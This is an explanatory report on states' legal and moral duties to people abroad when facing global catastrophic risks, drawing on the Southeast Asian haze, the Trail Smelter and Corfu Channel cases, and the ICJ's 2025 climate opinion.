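# State duties to people abroad in the face of global catastrophic risks, and how governments can be bound to cooperate

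## Background: how states come to owe duties, and why shared dangers strain the system

International law is the set of rules that states accept as governing their dealings with one another. Most of a government's duties to the public are to people inside its borders, under its own constitution and statutes. Lawyers call a state's duty concerning people or places outside its territory an extraterritorial obligation. Many of these duties grew out of ordinary disputes between neighbouring states over smoke, rivers and shipping. States now have to apply the same body of law to pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

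Smoke from fires in one country can still harm people in others. In 2015 people in Indonesia set fires to clear land for palm oil and other crops, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. In unusually dry weather, the fires spread across Sumatra and Indonesian Borneo, and the smoke drifted over Malaysia and Singapore. In *Public health impacts of the severe haze in Equatorial Asia*, Koplitz, Mickley and colleagues estimated 100,300 excess deaths across the three countries. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia haze in 2015 may have caused more than 100,000 premature deaths* puts 91,600 of them in Indonesia, 6,500 in Malaysia and 2,200 in Singapore.

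These figures come from a model of how much smoke from each patch of burning land reached people downwind. The researchers used that exposure to estimate early deaths, with a range of 26,300 to 174,300. The Jakarta Post (2016) reported that the Indonesian government counted 19. A government lawyer preparing a claim would have to resolve this disagreement about the death toll before arguing the law. The model would help with part of that, because it can trace smoke deaths to the province where the fires burned.

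The fires came back in 2026. By 13 October, Indonesia's health ministry had linked them to 283,270 cases of respiratory illness in seven provinces, according to AsiaOne's *Why is the haze so bad in Southeast Asia this year?* (2026).

### What counts as a global catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill or ruin the lives of a large share of humanity, in many countries at once. Researchers disagree about how large the share must be. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) uses a loss of 10% or more of the world's population. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster risk office, uses the same figure but also includes events that would alter humanity's future course. Sundaram and Mani list other thresholds, from 10 million deaths to a quarter of humanity, and concede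 that the numbers are somewhat arbitrary.

The haze does not come close to meeting the 10% test. COVID-19 also falls far short, with 7 million recorded deaths and perhaps 20 million in all. So does the 1918 influenza, which killed about 5% of humanity on the highest estimate.

However, none of these thresholds has legal force. A state can break its duties to a neighbour by causing a few deaths, or none, and much of the law that applies to haze would also apply to something far worse. Small cases are therefore important, because lawyers have precedents for haze but none for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

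### Where a state's duties come from

No world legislature exists. International law starts from sovereignty, the principle that each state governs its own territory and answers to no higher authority there. States' duties therefore rest mostly on consent, and they have four main sources.

Treaties are the most familiar source of these duties. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and many treaties allow a party to leave. The members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted an agreement on haze in 2002, and it entered into force in November 2003. Indonesia, where the fires that caused the haze burned, stayed outside it for more than ten years because its parliament did not approve it until September 2014. Indonesia's joining has not solved the problem. In September 2026, Malaysia called for ASEAN to rethink the pact, and experts in CNA's *Malaysia wants ASEAN to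 rethink its haze pact* (2026) doubted that the region could meet its goal of being haze-free by 2030 without stronger enforcement.

Consent is a tolerable basis for law when a few neighbours can bargain over a shared river, but a much weaker one when the danger can start almost anywhere and a single state outside the agreement can undo the work of the rest. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons.

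Customary international law partly fills the gap. It consists of rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Anyone who relies on a customary rule has to prove both the general practice and the acceptance. A state may escape a rule if it objected persistently while the rule was forming, but not if it stayed silent. Rhodes and Kemp give the example of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, whose ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war now binds every state as custom, whether or not it joined. For dangers that cross borders, the most important customary duty is the harm prevention rule, which requires a state to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm beyond its borders.

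General principles are ideas common to national legal systems, such as good faith and the duty to repair damage one has wrongfully caused. Courts use them mainly to fill gaps and seldom decide a case on them alone.

The last source is the UN Security Council. Under the UN Charter, member states agree in advance to carry out the Council's decisions, so a decision can bind all of them at once without any new signature. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council required states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors, and it did so faster than any treaty conference could have. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a decision, and these are the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Sundaram and Mani point out that the Council has enforced that treaty only against the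 spread of nuclear weapons, and not the five powers' own promise to disarm.

### When a state is responsible

A state may owe a duty and still not be answerable for a particular disaster. The law of state responsibility governs when it is answerable. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in a series of articles in 2001. International courts treat much of their content as customary international law, although the articles are not a treaty. A claim proceeds in three steps.

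1. Attribution is the legal step that treats the act of a person or body as the act of the state. The acts of ministries, legislatures, courts, police and armies all count, as do those of provinces and cities, even when officials exceed their instructions.
2. Breach means that the attributed conduct fell short of a duty that bound the state at the time. Conduct includes failing to act. A state may have an excuse, such as an overwhelming event beyond its control.
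3. Consequences follow from breach. The state must stop the wrong if it is still going on, and must make full reparation by restoring what it can, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong.

A private company's acts usually do not count as acts of the state. A plantation company that burns peatland, for example, does not act for Indonesia merely because Indonesia registered the company and licensed the plantation. The company's act becomes the state's if the law gave the company public powers and it was using them, if it acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the act as its own.

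The state can still be responsible, because its own failure to regulate the company is also conduct. The best-known example is the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran by militants in November 1979. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held in 1980 that the initial attack was not Iran's act, but that Iran had broken its duties by failing to protect the embassy. The Court treated the continued occupation as Iran's own act once Iran's leaders had endorsed it.

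Lawyers acting for Singapore or Malaysia over haze from fires in Indonesia would make a similar argument. They would focus on what Indonesia's legislature had banned, whether inspectors enforced the ban, and how quickly the government responded once the fires spread, rather than on who started them.

### Effort, outcome and soft law

Whether such failings breach a duty depends on what the duty demands. An obligation of conduct requires a state to make a certain effort, and the state can meet it even if the harm still happens. An obligation of result is met only if the state achieves the required outcome. The harm prevention rule is an obligation of conduct, and lawyers call its standard of care due diligence. A promise never to stockpile biological weapons is an obligation of result, so a state that holds a stockpile has broken it, however sincerely its officials tried to get rid of the weapons.

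The 2026 fires show why it matters whether a state owes an obligation of conduct or of result. Indonesia deployed more than 60,000 people and around 50 aircraft against the fires, and its police said that 223 individuals and nine companies could face action. But AsiaOne reported criticism of the government's reluctance to declare a national disaster, which would have released resources sooner. By mid-October the government had also not accepted offers of help from Malaysia and Singapore. Under an obligation of result, the smoke over Kuala Lumpur would establish a breach regardless of these facts, whereas under an obligation of conduct they would be most of the evidence. States accept obligations of conduct more readily for dangers that they cannot fully control, but breaches of these obligations are harder to prove.

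All of this assumes a binding rule, but states also accept declarations, guidelines and standards that are not legally binding, known as soft law. Binding rules and soft law are often used together. For example, the International Health Regulations legally require member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) to notify it of certain outbreaks, but if the WHO's Director-General then declares an international emergency, the recommendations that follow are not binding.

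States do not always comply with binding rules. Sundaram and Mani cite a review of the COVID-19 period which found that many countries applied the Regulations only in part, knew too little about them or deliberately ignored them. Soft law does not bind states, but it can help to prove a custom or show what a careful government would have done.

### A duty abroad is not the same as a power abroad

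The word "extraterritorial" causes confusion because lawyers also use it for a state's power to apply its own laws to conduct in other countries. Singapore, for example, used this power in its *Transboundary Haze Pollution Act 2014* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2014), which covers conduct that "causes or contributes to haze pollution in Singapore", even when the burning takes place abroad. Tan (2015), in *The ‘Haze’ Crisis in Southeast Asia*, called the act a dramatic piece of legislation.

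Singapore's environment ministry, MSE (2014), defended the bill in Parliament by citing the objective territorial principle, which lets a state apply its law to conduct that begins abroad and takes effect on its territory. Indonesia still questioned the Act because the ASEAN agreement contains no such liability.

Singapore has since gone further. Begum (2026), in *Singapore’s stronger haze law could make non-compliant companies ‘corporate pariahs’*, reports that the government served notices requiring ten Indonesian firms to take preventive action against the fires. On 4 November 2026 Parliament raised the maximum fine from S$2 million to S$20 million. It also gave the government power to act before the smoke arrives and to cut offending firms off from business in Singapore. The responsible minister still called the law "not a silver bullet" (CNA, *Enhanced haze law 'not a silver bullet',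 international cooperation remains crucial*, 2026).

None of this creates a duty to people abroad. Singapore is using its power over foreign firms to protect people at home, whereas Indonesia may owe a duty in respect of Singapore's residents although it has no power to legislate for them. More than nine in ten of the estimated deaths in 2015 were in Indonesia, and an Act about haze in Singapore does nothing directly for those victims. Singapore also demanded information from ten companies registered in Singapore, including Wilmar International. It plainly may regulate such companies, but the Act does not settle whether it has a duty to restrain them for the sake of people in Sumatra.

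### Which catastrophic risks international law covers

In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp published the fullest survey of the treaties and institutions that cover each danger. The table groups their findings by how much law exists and includes later changes where they matter.

| Risk | Coverage | Main arrangements | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Dedicated treaties | Non-Proliferation Treaty; 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons; regional nuclear-free zones | Nuclear-armed states remain outside the ban; little planning for the aftermath |
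| Biological and chemical weapons | Dedicated treaties | A convention on each | No inspection system for biological weapons |
| Pandemics | Dedicated treaties | International Health Regulations; Pandemic Agreement, adopted in 2025 | Weak national preparedness and little enforcement |
| Climate change | Dedicated treaties | 1992 Framework Convention; Kyoto Protocol; Paris Agreement | No mechanism for abrupt, self-reinforcing change; no limits on extracting fossil fuels |
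| Ecological collapse | Mixed | Treaties on ozone, biodiversity and some chemicals | Only scattered rules on nitrogen, phosphorus and freshwater |
| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | Fragments | 1976 ban on hostile uses; a non-binding decision of 2010 | No binding rules made for civilian use |
| Asteroid impact | Fragments | A UN committee; networks for warning and for planning space missions | Little preparation for an actual impact |
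| Super-volcanic eruption | Almost nothing | Networks of scientists | No global body with a mandate |
| Advanced AI | Almost nothing | Principles, standards and company commitments | No treaty aimed at catastrophic risk |

Parts of the survey are out of date. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than catastrophe. Sundaram and Mani still singled out AI as a notable gap in May 2025.

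A dedicated treaty does not guarantee protection either. At the time of the survey, the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban had around 500 staff, a budget of about €70 million and a system of inspections, while the biological weapons ban had a support unit of three people. The clearest success in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer. Rhodes and Kemp credit its enforcement mechanism and its restrictions on trade with states that stayed out, which penalised states for refusing consent. Few of the other treaties in the table have comparable measures.

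Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to catastrophic risks or watch for new ones. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025), experts writing on five different dangers all concluded that global governance must improve.

Sundaram and Mani say it is almost impossible to state with certainty who the duty-bearers would be, because catastrophes on this scale have not happened yet. That seems too pessimistic as a statement of law. Duties to prevent harm apply before the harm occurs, so a state can breach an obligation to regulate or to notify before any catastrophe happens. Their point is stronger as a warning about proof, since no court has applied these rules to anything so large.

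Where no treaty exists, states' duties come from custom. The International Court of Justice affirmed in 1996 that states must ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. Rhodes and Kemp accept that this duty is relevant to solar geoengineering, but think its application is highly uncertain and doubt that it would deter a determined government.

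## Deciding whom a government must protect

International law sets a minimum for what states owe one another. Above that minimum, a government has to decide whose losses to count when it spends money or restricts an industry to reduce a global danger. It also has to defend the decision to the people who pay for it.

Suppose that a network of laboratories for detecting new viruses costs 100 and averts an expected loss of 1,000 worldwide. (An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.) A government that counts only benefits to its own public would decline to build the network if its country would bear 4% of the loss, because it would pay 100 for a benefit of 40. It would build the network if its country's share were 15%, because the benefit would be 150. It would decline at any share below 10%, even though the network would leave the world 900 better off.

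Whether the country that would bear 4% of the loss may decline depends on what it owes the people who would bear the other 96%. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about this.

### Duties to fellow citizens

Most governments assume that they work for their own citizens. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave an influential defence of this view in 2005.

1. A state forces its members to obey its rules.
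2. It also acts in their name. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of course notes, quotes Nagel's description of each member as both a subject and "one of those in whose name its authority is exercised".
3. People whom a state coerces in their own name can demand that it justify arbitrary inequalities among them.
4. Foreigners do not stand in this relation to the state, so they cannot make the same demand.

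*Outsiders* (Singer 2004) quotes the British political theorist David Miller's objection that "universalism rests upon an implausible account of ethical motivation". Miller thinks moral principles must accommodate the fact that most people care more about those close to them. A finance minister might say that voters pay taxes to protect themselves and were never asked to insure the rest of the world.

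*Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* presents Nagel's argument as limited to egalitarian justice, meaning how equally people should share wealth and opportunity. The argument may explain why Denmark need not equalise incomes between Danes and Bolivians, but it does not imply that Denmark may expose Bolivians to a dangerous virus.

States also coerce outsiders, as the legal philosopher Angela Müller argues in a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook on Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations*, edited by Gibney, Erdem Türkelli and colleagues (2022). A state can coerce foreigners who had no say in authorising its acts. If coercion is what calls for justification, people coerced without a vote seem to have a stronger complaint than those who have one.

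A defender of Nagel can answer that endangering people is different from claiming their obedience. A state whose reactor spreads fallout across a border may injure the people there, but it does not demand that they obey it. This answer preserves the claim about equality, but does not settle what a state owes to the people it endangers. Nagel did accept a "minimal humanitarian morality" towards foreigners, which Müller reads as little more than a duty not to commit atrocities.

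On this view, then, the 4% country may decline to fund the laboratories, at least if it did not create the danger.

### Duties to every person

Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher, argued in 1972 that it makes no moral difference whether the person he helps is a neighbour's child or a stranger in Bengal. Critics replied that people plainly have special obligations to their own family and country. Singer answers that strong feelings prove little, since people in other periods felt just as sure that they should favour their own race or religion. He proposes that such a preference is acceptable only if someone who gave equal weight to everyone's interests would approve of people having it.

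Parents' preference for their own children is defensible because children generally do better with loving parents, and attempts to suppress the preference have gone badly. Some early Israeli kibbutzim raised children communally and discouraged favouritism, but mothers crept into the nursery at night to hold their own children.

Preference for compatriots is harder to justify. The philosopher Robert Goodin defends it as an efficient division of labour, arguing that people do better when one state is clearly responsible for each of them, just as patients do better when each has an assigned doctor. Singer accepts this only where states have resources to match the number of people in their care, and many do not. Catastrophic risks add another difficulty, because the danger may come from outside the responsible state's control. Samoa's government may be responsible for protecting Samoans from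 an engineered virus, but it has no power to inspect the foreign laboratory that makes one.

Other philosophers reach similar conclusions by arguing from rights. Simon Caney, whom Müller cites, holds that moral principles apply wherever human actions affect others, across borders and whether or not states accept them. Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that each basic right creates three duties: to avoid depriving people of it, to protect them from deprivation by others, and to help those already deprived. A government can accept a duty not to deprive people anywhere of their basic rights and still dispute how to divide the costs of protecting and helping them.

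The main worry about equal concern is that it demands too much. The 4% country would have to pay 100, and then pay for the next measure and the one after that, until its own schools and hospitals suffered. No elected government could keep this up. Singer replies to Miller that affection hardly explains duties to compatriots either, because most citizens of a large country are strangers to one another. If weak motivation cancelled duties to foreigners, it would cancel many duties to fellow citizens too.

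That is a good answer to the claim that foreigners are owed nothing, but a less convincing case for giving them equal weight. The measure in the worked example can be justified without equal weight. People abroad stand to lose 960. If the government counts each unit of their loss at one-sixteenth of a citizen's, that adds 60 to the domestic gain of 40, and the measure breaks even. A government that still declines is treating foreigners' losses as worth less than about 6% of its own citizens' losses, and it should be asked to acknowledge this.

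### Müller's argument from human rights

Müller uses the idea of equality to make an argument specifically about states. People have human rights because they are human, and in that respect everyone is equal. Justice requires treating equals equally. A right also implies an obligation on someone, so if the rights are universal, the presumption should be that the obligations are too. Anyone who wants a state's obligations to stop at the border therefore has to justify the limit.

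Müller (2024), *States, Human Rights, and Distant Strangers*, adds that states are both the greatest threat to human rights and the bodies best able to protect them. People usually cannot vote against a foreign government, and they find it hard to sue it or influence its public debate, so they depend more than its own citizens do on a rule that binds it. Müller's examples of how states can now do harm abroad without sending soldiers include cyberattacks and automated weapons.

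A universal right is not necessarily a right against every state. A child in Peru has a right to education, but that does not mean Norway must build the school. Müller allows for this by accepting that the home state can carry the primary obligation, because it is usually best placed to protect people. On this account, territory is only a "rule of coordination", a phrase Müller takes from the lawyer Yuval Shany. Müller also excludes distant effects that a state could not have foreseen, or could not have changed by lawful and proportionate means.

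When the home state cannot protect its people from a danger that starts abroad, there is no longer a practical reason to look only to that state for protection. The argument is therefore stronger for catastrophic risks than for schools. But a burden of proof only determines who must give reasons, and a government may be able to meet it by showing, for instance, that another state is better placed to act.

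### States as trustees for humanity

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) argues that states hold their power partly as trustees, for the benefit of other people. He compares sovereignty in the past to owning a large estate separated from other properties by rivers or deserts. States today are so closely connected that one government's decisions regularly affect people who had no say in them. Benvenisti therefore considers the older view of sovereignty inequitable and undemocratic, and concludes that governments must take account of effects abroad even where no treaty requires it.

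The duty is modest. An earlier version, *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2011), describes it as "minimal other-regarding obligations". A government could meet much of it by consulting foreign health ministries before it licensed a high-risk laboratory, recording the expected effects abroad, and publishing its reasons.

Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent, two legal scholars, go further. Criddle and Fox-Decent, in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), argue that a state's authority to govern itself depends on meeting duties of this kind. In Criddle and Fox-Decent (2019), *Mandatory Multilateralism*, they deny that states are always free to stay out of joint arrangements. The abstract, which *Criddle & Fox-Decent: Mandatory Multilateralism* (2019) reproduces, lists five areas in which international law already requires joint action:

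- rival claims to territory;
- conflicting legal entitlements;
- common resources;
- threats to international peace and security;
- grave human rights abuses and international crimes.

Climate change fits under common resources, and a deliberate biological attack under peace and security. An accident with an AI system or in a private laboratory would be harder to place.

Trusteeship has an ugly history because European empires described themselves as trustees for the peoples they conquered. In Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), Benvenisti replies that his version gives foreigners a voice in a state's own decisions without allowing that state to intervene in theirs.

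The reply answers the colonial objection but not a more practical one. A trustee with two groups of beneficiaries needs a rule for when their interests conflict, and a duty to "take into account" foreign interests does not provide one. The government of the 4% country could hear every foreign objection and still decline. Trusteeship is therefore a better basis for clauses that require states to give notice, consult and explain their decisions than for deciding how much a state must pay.

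### The duty not to export danger

A government can reject all of the above and still accept that it must not endanger people abroad. That duty follows from just two premises, that whoever creates a serious danger must answer to the people it threatens, and that a border between them does not change who created it. Whether states must also help people in need is a separate question.

The idea is old. In 1793 an American judge, James Wilson, addressed the grand jury in *Henfield's Case*, the prosecution of an American who had served on a French privateer. Seamone (2003), in *The Duty to "Expect the Unexpected"*, quotes Wilson's view that nations have duties to all of humanity, and that "the first degree of this duty is to do no injury", with doing good coming after that. The legal scholar Mattias Kumm, whom Müller cites, gives a modern version of the idea, arguing that international law must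 regulate a state's conduct where it harms people abroad in ways that raise questions of justice, whether or not that state consents.

Suppose now that the danger in the worked example comes from the 4% country's own laboratories, and that making them safe costs 100. If the government counted only its own public, it would still refuse to pay, because it would still lose 60. But it would now be saving 100 by leaving people abroad with an expected loss of 960. That is much harder to defend than declining to buy protection for foreigners, which may be ungenerous.

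Almost every activity exports some risk, however, including flying, farming and generating power, so a duty to export none would rule out most of modern life. The duty is usually limited to significant harm and reasonable care, as in the legal rule of harm prevention. States also accept from one another many of the same small risks they impose.

Duties are harder to assign when harm is cumulative. If a country with low emissions cut them, it would make no visible difference to the climate. But if that excused one country, it would excuse many others, so the duty has to apply to each state's share of the total.

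The duty also barely applies to asteroids and naturally occurring diseases, which no state creates. It does apply to a government that conceals an outbreak, since concealment makes a natural danger worse for everyone else.

### How far self-interest goes

Officials often prefer an argument that avoids moral claims about foreigners. On this argument, states must cooperate to meet their duty to protect their own citizens, because some dangers are too great for any country to handle alone. Seamone, writing about asteroid impacts, calls this "cooperative preservation". Seamone's main precedent is infectious disease. By the mid-1800s, governments had realized that they needed to control disease together as well as at home.

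The premises support only a weaker conclusion, that a government should cooperate when its own public gets more out of the arrangement than it puts in. The 4% country does not meet that condition if it has to fund the laboratories alone.

Sharing the cost can make action worthwhile for a country that would not gain enough to pay for it alone. Three countries that each bear 4% of the loss would gain 40 each, so they could split the cost of 100 and pay about 33 each. If every country paid in proportion to its benefit, a 4% country would pay only 4. Its government therefore has a reason to negotiate, but it also has a reason to free ride by waiting in the hope that the 15% country pays for everything.

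Governments also do not reliably act in their public's interest. Most of the estimated deaths from the 2015 haze were in Indonesia, so protecting Indonesians alone would have justified spending a great deal on fire prevention. But the people who gain from clearing land cheaply often do not breathe the smoke themselves.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) test how much spending on prevention a country's self-interest can justify, applying the cost-benefit method that US agencies already use. They consider a ten-year package that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear risk reduction and AI safety research. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion and assume that it would lower the probability of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

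1. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's chance of dying in one is at least five in nine.
2. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 lives saved in expectation.
3. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million. (Agencies derive such values from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk.) At that value the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
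4. The benefit arrives later than the cost, so they discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

The package passes, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The same reduction in risk would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. More than 96% of those people live outside the United States, and the calculation gives them no weight.

The 0.1-point reduction is the weakest figure. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimates to calculate a risk of about 1.85% per decade from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so the package would have to remove about a twentieth of that risk. They consider this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more realistic, but they do not demonstrate either figure. On their most cautious assumptions, the case fails if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points.

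The case for the pandemic measures is stronger. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so it would be worth spending up to $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. The pandemic part of the package costs less than that.

The result also depends on the country's size. For a country of 5 million people with American incomes, the same reduction in risk would be worth about $10 billion, a small fraction of the package's cost. Even the United States would reject a measure that cost $1 trillion for the same benefit, although a coalition could afford it. Shulman and Thornley likewise consider the shift from fossil fuels to renewable energy too expensive for any nation to justify by self-interest alone, but worthwhile for nations that coordinate.

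Self-interest thus gives large, rich countries good reason to spend much more on their own, and other countries good reason to fund work jointly. It gives a small country little reason to pay for anything alone, and it gives no country a reason to stop a danger that falls entirely on others.

### Where the views agree and where they part

The table applies each view to the 4% country, first as the source of the danger and then as a bystander.

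| View | The country creates the danger | The danger arises elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to fellow citizens | Must avoid the gravest harms abroad; anything further is disputed | May decline |
| Equal concern for every person | Must act | Must act, or pay a fair share |
| Trusteeship | Must weigh the foreign loss and hear those affected | Must consider joining a common effort |
| No exporting of danger | Must take reasonable care | May decline |
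| National self-interest alone | Declines | Declines unless others share the cost |

The moral views come closest to agreeing when a country creates a grave danger for people abroad, which only pure self-interest freely permits. A campaigner or government lawyer who needs broad support should therefore start by showing, where the facts allow, that the danger comes from the state's own territory or from activities it controls. Paying to protect others from dangers the state did not create needs a further argument, based either on equal concern for people everywhere or on a bargain that benefits each side.

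People often confuse giving aid with avoiding harm. Donating vaccines against a natural disease is aid, and a minister who presents it as a duty not to cause harm is easy to rebut. The reverse mistake is worse, because a state that treats safety rules for its own laboratories as generosity to foreigners will tend to cut those rules when money is short.

The views also differ on future generations. Unborn people cannot authorise a state's power, so Nagel's argument fits them poorly. For those who think everyone counts equally, date of birth is as arbitrary as place of birth. The duty not to export danger extends fairly naturally to future people, because buried waste or a damaged climate can harm them too.

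Trusteeship has gained some judicial support. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" when discussing fairness between generations. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, calls this a striking convergence with the 2013 theory and argues that the opinion rejects a purely domestic idea of sovereign responsibility. Lawyers should be careful about citing the phrase to support duties to people abroad, because the Court used it about duties between generations.

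Governments also need to separate the claim that people who will live later should not inherit a ruined world from the claim that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future people never existed. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people reject the second claim, and that acting on it would require a government to demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They think voters would not tolerate this.

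Their alternative is to count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. They consider $1.65 billion a year, or $5 from each American, enough for extensive refuges where survivors could later rebuild civilisation. This approach keeps the policy democratic, but it makes protecting future people depend on present voters' generosity. Someone who believes future people have rights will find that inadequate, since rights do not normally depend on how much others are willing to pay.

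## Testing for a duty to prevent harm across borders

The moral duty not to export danger closely resembles a legal duty, the harm prevention rule. A lawyer can apply the rule to a particular danger by asking five questions in order.

1. Does the activity take place on the state's territory, or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control?
2. Does the activity create a risk of significant harm beyond the state's borders?
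3. Did the state know of the risk, or should it have known?
4. Did the state take the measures that due diligence demands?
5. Did the state assess the risk and, where necessary, notify and consult other states?

The duty arises only if the answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 are all yes. If it does arise, a no to question 4 or 5 suggests a breach.

Courts and tribunals gradually developed the test for a duty to prevent harm across borders, mostly in disputes over smoke, mines and rivers. The International Court of Justice combined the parts of the test on 23 July 2025, in a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN body, in this case the General Assembly, and does not decide a dispute between states.

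### An activity under the state's jurisdiction or control

The first clear statement of the rule came from a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, Canada. The smelter, run by a private company about 11 kilometres from the United States border, emitted sulphur dioxide that damaged crops and timber in Washington State. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage up to the end of 1931, and the two governments sent the rest of the dispute to an arbitral tribunal. In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States a further $78,000 for damage between 1932 and October 1937. In its final award, in 1941, the tribunal found no proof of later damage but limited the smelter's sulphur emissions and required regular measurements of gas and weather.

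Lawyers cite the 1941 award for one sentence, in which the tribunal said that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Because the rule covers uses that a state permits, Canada was answerable for a company that did not act on its behalf. The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada had already agreed to pay for whatever damage the tribunal found.

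Control can extend beyond territory, for instance to a ship that flies the state's flag. (The word "jurisdiction" has a different meaning in human rights treaties, where it describes a relation between a state and a person.)

A claimant also has to choose which activity to complain about. The Court's 2025 opinion covers the production, licensing and subsidising of fossil fuels as well as their use. Caroline Foster, a law professor at the University of Auckland, infers that exports count too. Her paper *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (2025) quotes Judges Bhandari and Cleveland, who said that fossil fuels "are produced in order to be burned". A claim against a coal exporter could therefore focus on the mining licence, which the exporting state controls, instead of the power station abroad.

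### A risk of significant harm abroad

The Trail Smelter tribunal awarded money for damage that had already happened. The modern rule applies as soon as there is a risk of harm. The International Law Commission set it out in 2001 in its articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, which are separate from its articles on state responsibility from the same year. Governments have not turned the prevention articles into a treaty, but courts use them as a guide to customary international law.

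The Commission covered harm to people, property and the environment. It explained "significant" harm as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial, which is a lower threshold than the tribunal's in 1941. It defined risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, so a government cannot dismiss a catastrophe merely because it is unlikely. The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, such as smoke, floodwater or germs, so they do not cover a banking crisis.

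The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which hears disputes under the UN convention on the subject, gave an advisory opinion on climate change on 21 May 2024 at the request of a group of small island states. It said that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution, and that the level of risk depends on both the probability and the severity of harm. The International Court of Justice adopted this approach to risk in 2025 and added that a state must do more as harm becomes more likely or more serious.

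Earlier judgments left some doubt about whether a state could break the rule if no harm followed. Jutta Brunnée, a law professor at the University of Toronto, considers the point settled. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), Brunnée points to the Court's statement that a failure to protect the climate may be wrongful "whether that act causes harm or not". A claimant needs to prove harm only when asking for compensation. This is essential for catastrophic risks, because a claimant who had to wait for the catastrophe would usually be too late to prevent it.

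Several governments argued in the 2025 proceedings that the rule covers only direct harm from one country to another, and that climate change is too cumulative and too global to qualify. The Court rejected this argument, relying on its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had already extended the rule to "areas beyond national control", such as the high seas. A rule that protects places belonging to no state cannot be limited to harm between countries, so the Court held that it also protects the climate system.

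Small contributors raise a harder objection, that their own cuts would make no visible difference. The Court cited figures from the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, showing that developed countries produced 57% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries produced 0.4%. It answered that the danger comes from the sum of all emissions, and that states must consider the cumulative effects of what they permit, even if nobody can work out a particular state's share of the harm.

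The Court's 2007 judgment that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica is a parallel. The Court said that a state could not excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have been too weak, because several states acting together might have succeeded. This reasoning is convincing on the duty to act, but it is much less helpful to a claimant seeking compensation, because a court would still have to decide how much of the damage from a particular flood a particular emitter is responsible for.

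### What the state knew or should have known

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The United Kingdom could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949, the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible because it had failed to warn the ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

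The Court allowed the United Kingdom to rely on inference to show that Albania knew about the mines, because a state's exclusive control of its territory makes it difficult for outsiders to collect evidence there. The Court would not presume knowledge from that control alone. But Albania had been watching the channel closely, and lookouts on the coast would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court concluded that Albania must have known, and later ordered it to pay £843,947.

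The judgment suggests two conditions, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The state must know of the potential harm and have a real chance of preventing or reducing it through reasonable action.

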